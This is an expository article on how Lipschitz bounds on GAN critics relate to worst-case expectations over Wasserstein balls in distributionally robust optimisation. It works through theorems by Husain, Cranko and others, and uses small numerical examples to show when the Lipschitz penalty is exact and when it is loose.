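# Lipschitz-constrained critics and robustness over Wasserstein balls

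## What are critics, Lipschitz bounds and Wasserstein balls?

In machine learning, a critic is a function that takes a sample, such as an image, and returns a number. It is trained to distinguish two probability distributions by returning higher numbers on samples from one than on samples from the other. The best-known critics belong to generative adversarial networks (GANs), where they supply the training signal for a model that produces artificial data. Many GANs impose a Lipschitz bound, which limits how steeply the critic's output may change as its input changes. GAN researchers adopted this bound mainly to make training more stable. Husain (2020), in *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs*, connected it to protection against an adversary who may replace a distribution with any other inside a "Wasserstein ball", the set of distributions reachable by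 moving probability mass a limited average distance.

### The game between generator and critic

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up GANs as a game between two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into a sample. The critic, which they called a discriminator, takes a sample and returns the probability D(x) that it came from the data. They likened the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Write P for the distribution of the data, µ for the distribution of the generator's output, and E_P for an average over samples from P. Training the discriminator raises the following quantity, and training the generator lowers it:

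E_P[log D(x)] + E_µ[log(1 − D(x))]

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator at each point is P(x) / (P(x) + µ(x)), where P(x) and µ(x) are densities. Substituting this into the formula gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much P and µ differ and is zero only when they coincide. So a generator trained against a perfect discriminator minimises this divergence between its output and the data. Real training only approximates this, because it alternates a few steps for one network with a step for the other.

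Suppose that all the data sit at the point 3 on a line and that the generator always outputs 0. Let the critic's raw score be h(x) = x − 1.5, and let the logistic function turn that score into a probability. The discriminator then returns 0.82 at 3 and 0.18 at 0, and the objective is −0.40. Multiplying the raw score by ten raises the objective to almost exactly 0, its upper limit, and nothing in the formula stops the critic from getting steeper. But the steep discriminator is almost flat at 0, where the generator's output sits, so it provides almost no gradient for the generator to follow. The upper limit would still be 0 if the generator output 2.9, so the best achievable value doesn't show which of the two outputs is closer to the data.

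*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) makes the same point with distributions on two parallel line segments in the plane. As long as the segments are apart, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions is constant, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which maximum-likelihood training minimizes, is infinite. Both drop to zero only when the segments coincide.

### The f-GAN objective

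The original game is one member of a family that Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, derived from f-divergences. An f-divergence takes the ratio of the two densities at each point, applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the result:

D_f(P‖µ) = ∫ µ(x) f(P(x)/µ(x)) dx

Different choices of f give the KL, Jensen–Shannon and χ² divergences, among others. To get from here to a critic, one needs the convex conjugate of f, which is f*(t) = sup over u of (ut − f(u)). A well-behaved convex function is the conjugate of its own conjugate, so f(u) = sup over t of (tu − f*(t)). Now put the density ratio in place of u. Each point x has its own best t, and these numbers together form a function h(x), which is the critic. The integral turns into two averages that anyone can estimate from samples. In Husain's notation:

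GAN_{f,H}(µ; P) = sup over h in H of E_P[h] − E_µ[f*(h)]

H is the set of critics that the training may choose from. If H holds every function, the supremum is the f-divergence itself, and under mild conditions the critic that attains it is the derivative f′ evaluated at the density ratio. A neural network covers only some functions, so in practice the supremum is a lower bound on the divergence. The original GAN corresponds to f(u) = u log u − (u + 1) log(u + 1) with h = log D. (That f equals −log 4 at u = 1 instead of 0, which is where the stray constant above came from.)

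The choice of H matters at least as much as the choice of f. For the KL divergence, f(u) = u log u and its conjugate is f*(t) = e^(t−1). On the two point masses, the critic x − 1.5 gives 1.5 − e^(−2.5), or about 1.42. Steeper critics give larger values without limit, because the KL divergence between two distributions with no point in common is infinite. If H contains only functions with slope at most 1, the supremum is 3, attained by the critic x + 1. With slope at most L, it is 3L.

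Pinto and Birmpa (2026), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling*, study this slope-limited KL objective. They point out that finite sets of real and generated samples generally have no points in common, so the ordinary KL divergence between them is usually infinite. A slope limit fixes this by requiring the critic to give similar scores to real and generated samples that lie close together.

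The divergence part disappears if f(1) = 0 and f is infinite everywhere else, which Husain's definition allows. Then f*(t) = t, and the objective becomes E_P[h] − E_µ[h], the difference between the critic's mean score on the data and on the generator's output. The supremum of this difference over an unrestricted H is infinite whenever P and µ differ. If H is the set of functions with slope at most 1, the objective is that of the Wasserstein GAN.

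### Slope and transport distance

The Lipschitz constant L of a function h is the largest value of |h(x) − h(y)| / d(x, y) over all pairs of distinct points, where d is a distance on the input space. A function with constant at most 1 is 1-Lipschitz. The critic x − 1.5 has L = 1, and the steepened version above has L = 10. The steepest part of a function determines L, so a function that is flat except for a single sharp step still has a large constant. L also depends on d. For images, a distance of one unit means something quite different when d adds up differences between pixels than when d compares the contents of the pictures.

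The Wasserstein-1 distance, W1, measures how far apart two distributions are by the work of turning one into the other. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the traditional picture of two piles of sand. A transport plan γ (formally a joint distribution of x and y, with P as the distribution of x and µ as that of y) lays down how much sand travels between each pair of places. W1 is the average distance travelled under the cheapest plan:

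W1(P, µ) = inf over γ of E_γ[d(x, y)]

The only plan in the example moves all the mass from 0 to 3, so W1 = 3. If the generator produced 0 and 3 with equal probability, half the mass could stay in place and W1 would be 1.5.

A theorem that goes by the name of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives a second way to compute the same number, with critics in place of plans:

W1(P, µ) = sup over 1-Lipschitz h of E_P[h] − E_µ[h]

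On the point masses, h(x) = x − 1.5 gives a difference in means of 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3. No 1-Lipschitz function can do better, because the two points are only 3 apart. Half of the theorem is almost as easy to prove in general. For any plan and any 1-Lipschitz h, the difference in means is the average of h(x) − h(y) over the pairs that the plan matches, and each of those terms is at most d(x, y). So every critic gives a lower bound on the cost of every plan. The harder half is proving that the best critic's lower bound equals the cost of the best plan.

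Kuhn and colleagues explain the critic in this formula as a price list. A haulier offers to buy sand where it lies and sell it back where the owner needs it. If the two prices differed by more than the cost of the trip, the owner would move the sand without the haulier, so the price list has to be 1-Lipschitz. The haulier in the example buys at −1.5 (the owner pays to have the sand taken away), sells at 1.5 and makes 3, which equals the cost of transport.

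A price list that maximizes profit is a Kantorovich potential, and so would be a perfectly trained Wasserstein critic. Potentials are not unique. Adding a constant to one gives another potential, and so does flattening x − 1.5 to the left of 0 and to the right of 3. W1 fixes the critic's slope along the route the mass takes and leaves the critic fairly free elsewhere.

Arjovsky and colleagues used the second formula because searching over transport plans is intractable for data such as images, whereas a network can be trained in the ordinary way to increase a difference of two averages. If the slope is capped at L instead of 1, the supremum is L times W1, which only rescales the generator's objective. When they trained a discriminator and a critic to separate two bell curves, the discriminator saturated and its gradients vanished, while the critic became nearly linear, with a usable slope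 everywhere. They limited the slope by clipping every weight of the network to a small interval, which they called "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". Later work, beginning with *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), often penalises the critic's gradient instead. The word "critic" also dates from this period. "Discriminator" fitted less well because the function no longer classifies anything or returns a probability, though many authors use both words for the same thing.

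The critic's objective equals W1 only if the critic reaches the supremum. Arjovsky and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and a trained network will usually fall somewhat short.

### Other classes of critic

Nothing in "largest difference in mean" is special to Lipschitz functions. Any class F of functions defines an integral probability metric (IPM):

d_F(P, µ) = sup over h in F of E_P[h] − E_µ[h]

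In *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition*, Chen, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Müller and describe an IPM as the largest discrepancy that a class of functions can detect. If the class is too limited, the IPM may be zero for two different distributions, in which case it is not strictly a metric. The table gives three IPMs for the running example and for a near miss.

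| Functions in F | Name of the IPM | Masses at 0 and 3 | Masses at 2.9 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at most 1 | Wasserstein-1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Absolute value at most 1 | Total variation (some authors halve it) | 2 | 2 |
| Largest absolute value plus slope at most 1 | Dudley metric | 1.2 | 0.095 |

Total variation, which is both an f-divergence and an IPM, gives near and far misses the same value, as Jensen–Shannon did earlier. The IPMs defined by the two classes with a slope limit can give them different values.

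### Balls of distributions

A distribution shift occurs when a model is used on data from a distribution Q that differs from its training distribution P. For example, a hospital might replace its scanner, making every image slightly darker. Nobody knows Q in advance, so one way to prepare is to define an uncertainty set, a collection of distributions that Q might plausibly be. This is usually done by choosing a distance and a radius ε, then including every distribution whose distance from the nominal distribution P is at most ε. The worst-case expectation of a loss is its largest average under any distribution in the set. For a score that should be high, it is the smallest average.

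Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means choosing a model by its worst-case expected loss. Kuhn and colleagues place it between stochastic programming, which trusts a single distribution, and robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst single outcome and can be overcautious. They credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. (Their own word for an uncertainty set is "ambiguity set".)

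The choice of distance determines what kind of shift the set can contain. P is normally a finite training sample, and the KL divergence of Q from P is infinite if Q puts any mass where P has none. A KL ball around a sample of a thousand photographs therefore contains only distributions over those same photographs. If P is the single point 3, the ball contains only P, whatever its radius. Husain notes the drawback that the population distribution, which is typically continuous, lies outside the ball. He states this for f-divergences in general, which is slightly too broad. Kuhn and colleagues explain that it holds when f grows faster than linearly, as it does for KL and the Pearson χ² divergence. Balls in total variation or reverse KL can include new points, although much of the DRO literature adds a condition that excludes them.

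A Wasserstein ball has no such limit, because mass may move anywhere as long as the total of mass times distance is at most ε. If ε = 0.3 and P puts all its mass at 3, the adversary can move all of it to 2.7, a tenth of it to 0, or a thousandth of it to 303. So one ball contains both slight changes to every sample and drastic changes to a few. Either of the first two shifts lowers the average score of the critic x − 1.5 from 1.5 to 1.2. How far the average can fall over the whole ball depends on the critic's slope.

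### What the adversary may shift

"Robust to a shift of size ε" is incomplete unless we specify what shifts. Husain's paper contains three things that are easy to confuse: results for a critic's scores, results for the objective used to train a generator, and a closing remark about classifiers built with the help of a GAN.

In the simplest case, the critic is already trained and the adversary changes the inputs it scores. If the adversary moves the data from 3 to 2.7 while the critic x − 1.5 stays fixed, the average score falls from 1.5 to 1.2.

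The adversary may instead change the data on which the generator trains. If the real data sit at 3 but the adversary moves the training set to 2.7, a generator that trains perfectly ends up at 2.7, because the critic also learns from the altered set. The goal in this case is to keep the generator close to the real data, and the scores of any particular critic are only a means to that goal.

Finally, an adversary may change the inputs of a system that uses the critic's score. For example, a filter might accept every sample whose score is above zero. If all the data moves from 3 to 2.7, the filter still accepts everything. If a tenth of the data moves to 0 instead, the filter rejects that tenth. Both shifts move the data by 0.3 on average and leave the average score at 1.2, so a guarantee on the average score would not distinguish a filter that works from one that fails on a tenth of its inputs.

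## When does a bound on slope give the worst case over a Wasserstein ball?

A function's Lipschitz constant always bounds how far an adversary can move the function's average within a Wasserstein ball. The adversary can reach this bound for some functions, but for others the bound is far too large. As a result, the average of a critic with a large constant can be harder to move than that of a critic with a small one.

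### The upper bound

Let h be a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, and let Q be any distribution with W1(Q, P) ≤ ε. Dividing h by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function, and by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality the means of such a function under Q and P differ by at most W1(Q, P). Multiplying by L again gives

E_Q[h] ≤ E_P[h] + εL

The same argument applied to −h gives the lower bound E_Q[h] ≥ E_P[h] − εL, which matters for a score that should stay high. For the critic x − 1.5, with the data at 3 and ε = 0.3, the average must stay between 1.2 and 1.8. Shifting the data to 2.7 brings the average down to the lower limit of 1.2.

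The proof uses only two properties of h, its bounded slope and its finite mean under P, so it works for a neural network as well as for a straight line. The same distance d must measure both the slope and the transport. If L limits the change in score per unit of pixel distance, the guarantee covers only a ball in pixel distance.

In practice, we have to compute or estimate L. Kuhn and colleagues point out that computing it is NP-hard even for some convex functions, and computing it exactly for neural networks is also intractable in general. An overestimate of L keeps the bound valid but makes it looser, while an underestimate, such as the largest gradient found at a few thousand sampled points, doesn't give a valid bound.

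### The exact worst case

To find out how much of the allowance the adversary can really use, charge a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of distance that mass travels. For any transport plan γ that turns P into Q by moving mass from points x to points y, at a cost of at most ε,

E_Q[h] ≤ λε + E_γ[h(y) − λ d(x, y)] ≤ λε + E_P[sup over y of (h(y) − λ d(x, y))]

The first inequality holds because the plan's transport bill is at most λε. The second holds because no destination can do better for mass that starts at x than the best destination. Every λ gives a valid upper bound, so we may take the lowest. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the lowest one is exact whenever ε is positive, the mean of h under P is not −∞ and h is upper semicontinuous (at a jump, it takes the higher value):

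sup over Q in the ball of E_Q[h] = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E_P[sup over y of (h(y) − λ d(x, y))] }

This turns a search over all distributions in the ball into a search over a single number, λ. It still takes a lot of computation, because each value of λ requires a separate search over y for every sample.

When λ = L, the inner supremum is h(x), because h(y) is never more than h(x) + L d(x, y). The formula then gives the Lipschitz bound, E_P[h] + εL. Raising λ above L only increases the first term, λε. Lowering λ below L decreases that term but may push the inner supremum above h(x) at some points, which increases the second term. The Lipschitz bound is therefore exact precisely when no λ below L gives a lower total.

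A multiplier λ smaller than L can give a much smaller bound. Let h be 0 up to x = 10, rise linearly to 1 between 10 and 10.01, and stay at 1 after that, so L = 100. If P is concentrated at x = 3 and ε = 0.3, the Lipschitz bound on the increase in the average is Lε = 30, although h never exceeds 1. At λ = 1/7.01, the penalty for moving from 3 to 10.01 equals the gain in h, so the inner supremum is 0 and the bound is 0.3/7.01, or about 0.043. The adversary reaches that value by sending 4.3% of the mass to 10.01. With the same ε, the adversary can raise the average of x − 1.5 by 0.3, seven times as much, although its Lipschitz constant is a hundred times smaller. Ranking critics by L therefore doesn't rank them by how far an adversary can move their average scores.

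### Convex functions on an unbounded space

Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, proved that the bound is exact if h is convex and its domain is a whole linear space. Formally, the theorem assumes that h is closed and convex with a finite Lipschitz constant, and that the domain is a separable Fréchet space, a class that includes R^n and many function spaces. The only assumption about P is that h has a finite mean under it.

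Kuhn and colleagues' proof for R^n constructs the adversary's strategy. Once a convex function starts to increase along a direction, it keeps increasing at least as fast. So the adversary picks the direction of steepest increase and moves a fraction q of the mass by a distance ε/q. Mass times distance is ε for every q, and as q shrinks, the average slope over the distance moved approaches L.

The function h(x) = log(1 + e^x) is the original GAN's loss on a generated sample with raw score x. It is convex and has L = 1, but its slope approaches 1 only as x becomes large. If P puts all its mass at 0 and ε = 0.3, the average loss starts at 0.693 and the bound is 0.993. Moving all the mass to 0.3 raises the average to 0.854. Moving a tenth of it to 3 gives 0.929, and moving a hundredth of it to 30 gives 0.986. No distribution in the ball reaches 0.993, but the adversary can get arbitrarily close.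 For curved functions like this one, the bound therefore gives the worst case only if the adversary can move a tiny fraction of the data arbitrarily far.

Convexity helps the adversary only in raising the average. Moving all the mass to −0.3 lowers the average of the same function the most, but only by 0.139, less than half of what the bound allows. For a critic whose score should stay high, the worst case is the lowest average, so the result of Cranko and colleagues gives equality for concave critics. A linear critic is both convex and concave, which is why x − 1.5 gave equality in both directions.

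Neural networks are rarely either. For a nonconvex h, Cranko and colleagues limit the slack by means of the convex envelope h̄, the largest closed convex function that lies nowhere above h. The worst case for h is at least the worst case for h̄, and their theorem gives the latter exactly:

E_P[h̄] + ε·Lip(h̄) ≤ sup over Q in the ball of E_Q[h] ≤ E_P[h] + ε·Lip(h)

The lower and upper bounds are close together if h is a convex function with small ripples. The lower bound is no use if h is bounded above on the whole space, as it is for a discriminator that outputs a probability. The envelope is then a convex function that is bounded above everywhere, so it must be constant. Its slope is 0, and the lower bound is no better than E_P[h], which the adversary gets without changing P. The "equals" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about convex functions, and most trained critics have only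 the upper bound.

### Saturating functions and bounded domains

*Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) uses the hard sigmoid to show that equality can hold at one radius and fail at another. This function h is 0 below −1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1 and stays there, so its Lipschitz constant L is 1/2. If P puts all its mass at 0, where h = 1/2, the adversary can raise the average by ε/2 as long as ε is at most 1. The bound is exact in that range even though h isn't convex. Beyond ε = 1, the worst-case average stays at 1 while the bound keeps growing.

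If P is at −3 instead, h is flat around the data. Moving mass to 1 gives the largest gain per unit distance, a gain of 1 over a distance of 4. The worst case is therefore ε/4 for every ε up to 4, half the bound of ε/2 given by L = 1/2.

This suggests measuring the slope from where the data are. Chu and colleagues replace L by the smallest constant L_P that satisfies |h(y) − h(x)| ≤ L_P d(x, y) for every data point x and every possible destination y. For the data at −3, this constant is 1/4. They prove that E_P[h] + εL_P is always an upper bound, and that it is exact if the adversary can find, for each data point, a destination at least ε away such that the average slope of h between the two is close to L_P, with h higher at the destination. The adversary sends a fraction ε/d(x, y) of each point's mass to its destination, which must be at least ε away because the fraction can't exceed 1. This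 condition replaces those of earlier equality results, which needed convexity, or a slope that h attains at a particular point or approaches at infinity.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if half the data is at 0 and half is at −3, the constants are 1/2 and 1/4 respectively, so the condition fails for the second half. But for ε up to 0.5, the adversary can use all of ε to move the points at 0, which raises the average by ε/2, the full bound.

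A bounded domain can cause slack even when h has no curvature. If inputs must lie between 0 and 4, the average of h(x) = x − 1.5 can't exceed 2.5. With P at 3, the upper bound is exact up to ε = 1 and too high for larger ε. Image data are also bounded, since pixel values lie in a fixed range. When Cranko and colleagues describe their result as tight on compact sets, such as images with pixel values in [0, 1], they are referring to their limit on the slack. The distribution in their proof puts all its mass where h is highest, so an adversary can't raise the average and the whole penalty εL is slack.

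However, the worst case can still have an exact formula when the domain is restricted. Chu and colleagues consider the function z log z + (1 − z) log(1 − z), with z = βx, on inputs x between 0 and 1. Its slope is unbounded near x = 0, so the ordinary Lipschitz bound is infinite. With β = 0.8 and the data at 0.5, the function rises from −0.673 to 0 as x falls to 0, an average rate of about 1.35. For every ε below 0.5, the exact worst case is −0.673 + 1.35ε.

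Kuhn and colleagues show in their survey that if h is the maximum of finitely many concave pieces, the worst case over the ball can be found without a bound on slope, by solving a finite convex program. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so in principle it can take this form, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. Exact reformulations are still unavailable for general nonconvex functions.

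### Husain's exact penalty

Husain approaches the problem from the other side, by looking for the penalty that makes the equation exact for every h. His theorem covers uncertainty sets built from any IPM, with F as the class of functions that defines it. It needs a measure of how complex a function is relative to F. Write Θ(h) for the smallest factor by which one must stretch F (more exactly, its closed convex hull) before it contains h. When F is the set of functions with slope at most 1, Θ(h) is the Lipschitz constant. The theorem is then

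sup over Q with d_F(Q, P) ≤ ε of E_Q[h] = E_P[h] + Λ(h)

Λ(h) = inf over h1 + h2 = h of { sup h1 − E_P[h1] + ε·Θ(h2) }

The exact penalty is therefore the smallest sum of two terms over all ways to split h into two parts, h1 and h2. The first term is the maximum of h1 minus its mean, which is the most an adversary could gain on h1, even with an unlimited budget. The second term is ε times the complexity of h2.

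Every split gives an upper bound. E_Q[h1] is at most the maximum of h1 for any Q, and E_Q[h2] is at most E_P[h2] + εΘ(h2) for any Q in the ball. Adding the two bounds gives the right-hand side. It is harder to show that the best split gives a bound equal to the worst case. Husain proves this by attaching a multiplier to the budget constraint and swapping a minimum with a maximum, a step that relies on the compactness of the space.

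Setting h2 = h recovers the Lipschitz bound, and setting h1 = h gives sup h, the limit that saturation imposes. For the sharp step between 10 and 10.01, the best h2 is a ramp from 0 at x = 3 to 1 at x = 10.01, with h1 = h − h2.

In the Wasserstein case, the right-hand side of the theorem is the same minimisation as the dual formula above. Adding a constant to h2 and subtracting it from h1 doesn't change the objective, so we may assume that the maximum of h1 is 0. Then h2 ≥ h everywhere, and the objective becomes E_P[h2] + ε·Lip(h2). The smallest function with slope at most λ that is at least h everywhere is sup over y of (h(y) − λ d(x, y)), the inner term of the dual.

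A simpler corollary takes h1 to be a constant b. A constant adds nothing to the penalty because its maximum equals its mean, so the penalty is at most ε times the smallest value of Θ(h − b) over b. The table lists this simpler penalty for six IPMs. The maximum mean discrepancy compares means of functions built from a kernel, which measures similarity between inputs. The last two rows use averages over a fixed reference distribution R.

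| IPM | Functions in F | Penalty per unit of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | Slope at most 1 | Lipschitz constant of h |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Kernel norm at most 1 | Smallest kernel norm of h − b |
| Total variation | Absolute value at most 1 | Half the range of h |
| Dudley metric | Largest absolute value plus slope at most 1 | Half the range plus the Lipschitz constant |
| Fisher IPM | Mean square under R at most 1 | Standard deviation of h under R |
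| Sobolev IPM | Mean squared gradient under R at most 1 | Root mean squared gradient under R |

Which property makes a critic robust depends on the choice of ball. A total-variation adversary can move a small share of the mass any distance, so the slope of h is irrelevant and only its range matters. The sharp step has a range of 1, so it counts as robust by that standard. The Sobolev penalty resembles the gradient penalties used in GAN training, but its corresponding ball isn't a Wasserstein ball.

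Husain also considers the two extreme choices of F. If F contains every bounded function, the ball contains only P, and the penalty is 0. If F contains only constants, the ball contains every distribution. The simpler penalty is then infinite for any nonconstant h, while the exact penalty is still correct and equals sup h − E_P[h].

### A worked example: h(t) = t + sin 2t

Husain illustrates the gap between the Lipschitz penalty and the exact penalty with h(t) = t + sin 2t, where P is a normal distribution centred at 0 and ε = 1. The slope of h is 1 + 2 cos 2t, which is never more than 3, so the Lipschitz penalty is 3. But h can be split into h1 = sin 2t and h2 = t. The first part contributes 1 because its maximum is 1 and its mean under P is 0, and the second contributes 1 because its slope is 1. The exact penalty is therefore at most 2.

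The theorem assumes a compact space and a bounded h, but in this example t ranges over the whole real line and h is unbounded. The dual formula needs neither assumption, so we can use it to check the answer. With λ = 1, mass that moves right from x to y has net gain h(y) − (y − x) = x + sin 2y, because the linear term of h rises by exactly the distance moved. The maximum is x + 1, reached where sin 2y = 1. Moving left gives less. The inner supremum is therefore x + 1, its average under P is 1, and adding λε = 1 gives 2. Since E_P[h] = 0, this confirms that the penalty is at most 2.

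Whether the worst case is exactly 2 depends on the width of the bell curve. If P is concentrated near 0, the adversary can move everything to the first wave top at π/4, which uses about 0.785 of the budget and raises the average by 1.785. Moving a tiny fraction of the mass very far to the right uses the remaining 0.215 and raises the average by another 0.215, for a total of 2. If the bell curve is very wide, the average distance to the next wave top on the right is π/2, which exceeds the budget, so some mass has to stay where it is. Solving the dual then gives λ of about 1.23 and a worst case of about 1.96.

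The slack between 2 and 3 also grows with the radius. At ε = 10 the Lipschitz penalty is 30, while the same split gives an upper limit of 11. The convex envelope of h is the line t − 1, so the lower limit from Cranko and colleagues is 9. The true value is therefore between 9 and 11. The Lipschitz constant overstates it almost threefold because the steep stretches of the wave are short, and at a large radius an adversary gains much more from the function's overall trend than from its steepest point.

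### Losses on inputs and labels

So far h has been a function of an input alone. In supervised learning it is a loss on pairs of an input and a label, so the transport distance must also specify how far apart two labels are. Usually, different labels are treated as infinitely far apart, so the adversary can alter a photograph of a cat but cannot relabel it as a dog. Cranko and colleagues show that their theorem carries over to this case, and that the loss only has to be convex in the input for each fixed label. Because no mass can move from one label to another, every distribution in the ball has the same proportion of cats and dogs as P. The guarantee therefore does not cover changes in how common each class is, or mislabelled examples.

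Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also consider the case where labels can change. The distance between two examples is then the distance between their inputs plus a finite θ times the difference between their labels, which are −1 and 1. A lower θ makes the ball larger. Suppose that a classifier gives each input x the score x and has the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − label · x). P puts all its mass on the input 3 with the label 1, so the loss is 0. Let ε = 0.1. If θ is infinite, labels can't change, and the worst-case loss is 0.1, which the adversary approaches by moving a tiny part of the mass far to the left. If θ = 0.5, flipping a label moves an example a distance of 1 and raises its loss from 0 to 4. The adversary can flip the label on a tenth of the mass, which gives an average loss of 0.4.

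For linear classifiers the Lipschitz bound turns into something familiar. If the loss is a function ℓ of label · (βᵀx), its Lipschitz constant in the input is that of ℓ times a norm of the weights β. Minimising the worst case over the ball then amounts to training with a norm penalty on the weights, as people did long before anyone gave it this interpretation. Wu and colleagues summarise earlier work as proving this equivalence for Lipschitz losses in general. The hard sigmoid shows that Lipschitz continuity alone isn't enough, though convexity of ℓ is. (They also prove that for Wasserstein balls of order above 1, a penalty of this form is exact only for convex losses that are linear or an absolute value.)

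### Small changes to every input

Much of the work on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, assumes a different adversary, who may move every input by up to ε but can't move one further in exchange for moving another less. The resulting quantity is the pointwise adversarial risk, E_P[sup over y within ε of x of h(y)]. Kuhn and colleagues show that on a compact domain it is also the worst case over the ball of distributions reachable from P without moving any mass further than ε.

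Moving every input by at most ε costs at most ε on average, so the pointwise adversary is a restricted version of the W1 adversary. Cranko and colleagues use this to put the quantities in order:

pointwise adversarial risk ≤ worst case over the W1 ball ≤ E_P[h] + εL

A Lipschitz bound therefore covers both adversaries. But robustness to small changes in every input doesn't imply robustness over the W1 ball. For the same hard sigmoid, with the data at −3 and ε = 1, the pointwise adversary can only reach −2, where h is still 0. The W1 adversary can move a quarter of the mass to 1, which raises the mean of h to 0.25, compared with the Lipschitz bound of 0.5.

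Cranko and colleagues also consider a pointwise adversary that may vary the allowance from one input to the next, provided that it averages at most ε. They prove that this adversary does as well as the W1 adversary when P has no atoms (single points with positive probability) and is supported on a compact set on which h is continuous. In the example, spreading the data over a tiny interval around −3 would let the adversary give an allowance of about 4 to a quarter of it and nothing to the rest. They add that finite samples meet the condition because finite sets are compact, but this seems to be a slip, since a finite sample consists entirely of atoms. With all the data at exactly −3, the adversary gains nothing because it has only one allowance to set, which can't exceed 1.

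Cranko and colleagues tested how large the gaps are in practice on 100 random classifiers. Each was a weighted sum of 100 Gaussian kernels centred on images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The weights were drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, and the kernel width was the median distance between images. For each classifier, they plotted the pointwise adversarial risk, estimated with a gradient-based search for the worst perturbation, against the Lipschitz-regularised risk E_P[h] + εL. The points lay close to the diagonal, so the gaps in the chain were small in total.

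This is better than their theory guarantees, because sums of Gaussian kernels are bounded and the convex envelope gives no useful limit on the slack. The search may also have missed the worst perturbation, in which case the true gaps are even smaller. But I think this is weak evidence about critics in GANs, because the classifiers were random rather than trained, and wide Gaussian kernels make smooth functions whose slope changes little over short distances. The sharp step and the wave had large slack because their steepest stretches were short, and a trained network can have many such stretches.

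## Is the trained critic itself robust?

A critic learns from two distributions, and an adversary may shift either of them. Write P+ for the real data and P− for the generated samples (P and µ in the notation so far). Suppose the adversary may replace each with any distribution within Wasserstein distance ε, which gives Q+ and Q−. By the Lipschitz bound, the mean score of the generated samples can rise by at most εL, and the mean score of the real data can fall by at most εL. The critic's loss is the generated mean minus the real mean, so

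E_Q−[h] − E_Q+[h] ≤ E_P−[h] − E_P+[h] + 2εL

Adding 2ε times the Lipschitz constant to the critic's loss therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With the data at 3 and the generated samples at 0, the critic x − 1.5 has a loss of −3. For ε = 0.3 the bound is −2.4, and the adversary reaches it by moving the data to 2.7 and the generated samples to 0.3.

Among critics with slope at most 1, ordinary Wasserstein training already finds the best one for this worst case. The adversary can swap a share ε/W of the real data for generated samples and vice versa, where W = W1(P+, P−). This shifts each distribution by ε and reduces the distance between them to W − 2ε. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, no critic with slope at most 1 can then have a loss below 2ε − W. A Kantorovich potential for the original pair has a loss of −W before the attack, so by the inequality above its loss never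 exceeds 2ε − W. This holds for every ε up to W/2, so a perfectly trained Wasserstein critic needs no extra robust training if robustness means keeping the two mean scores apart.

### Husain's theorem on exact penalties

Husain asks which functions make the penalty exact. His second theorem covers any IPM, and in the Wasserstein case it concerns bounded functions on a compact space. The worst-case mean of h over the ball around P equals E_P[h] + εL if and only if there is some distribution ν for which h minimises

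E_P[g] − E_ν[g] + ε·Lip(g)

over all bounded functions g. This expression is a critic's loss plus a Lipschitz penalty, with P as the generated samples and ν as the real data. The functions with an exact penalty are thus the optimal penalised critics, which is why Husain sees an intimate link between robustness and regularised binary classification.

If h attains the minimum, ν must itself be a worst-case shift of P. Doubling g doubles the expression, and a constant g makes it 0, so the minimum is 0 if there is one. When h attains it, E_ν[h] = E_P[h] + εL. No g makes the expression negative, so the means of a 1-Lipschitz function under ν and P never differ by more than ε, and ν lies in the ball. Conversely, any distribution in the ball that attains the bound can serve as ν. The theorem therefore reduces to the statement that the bound is exact when some distribution in the ball attains it.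 It does not imply that the bound is exact for a critic trained on a given pair of distributions.

Husain's second corollary does start from a given pair. Let h* minimise E_P−[g] − E_P+[g] + ε·Lip(g), and let L be its Lipschitz constant. Then the Lipschitz bound is exact on both sides:

- the lowest mean of h* over the ball around P+ is E_P+[h*] − εL
- the highest mean of h* over the ball around P− is E_P−[h*] + εL

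He takes this to imply that the trained classifier is "still positive" around P+ and still negative around P−.

### The half-distance limit

The two equalities are correct, but they don't support that reading. The calculation that shows this requires only Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, but it is not in Husain's paper.

If a critic has Lipschitz constant L, its two means differ by at most LW, so its penalised loss is at least L(ε − W). Non-negative multiples of a Kantorovich potential attain this bound. If ε < W, scaling up the potential lowers the loss without limit, so there is no minimiser. If ε > W, only constant functions minimise the loss, so a non-constant minimiser exists only when ε = W. On the point masses, the critic a(x − 1.5) with a ≥ 0 has a penalised loss of a(ε − 3). With ε = 0.3 the loss falls without limit as a grows, with ε = 4 it is lowest at a = 0, and with ε = 3 it is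 zero for every a.

At ε = W, the ball around P+ contains P−, so the adversary can replace all the real data with generated samples. The critic's mean then becomes E_P−[h*], consistent with the corollary's first equality. For the point masses, the mean of x − 1.5 falls from 1.5 to −1.5. No critic can have a positive mean throughout the ball around P+ and a negative mean throughout the ball around P−, because both balls contain P−.

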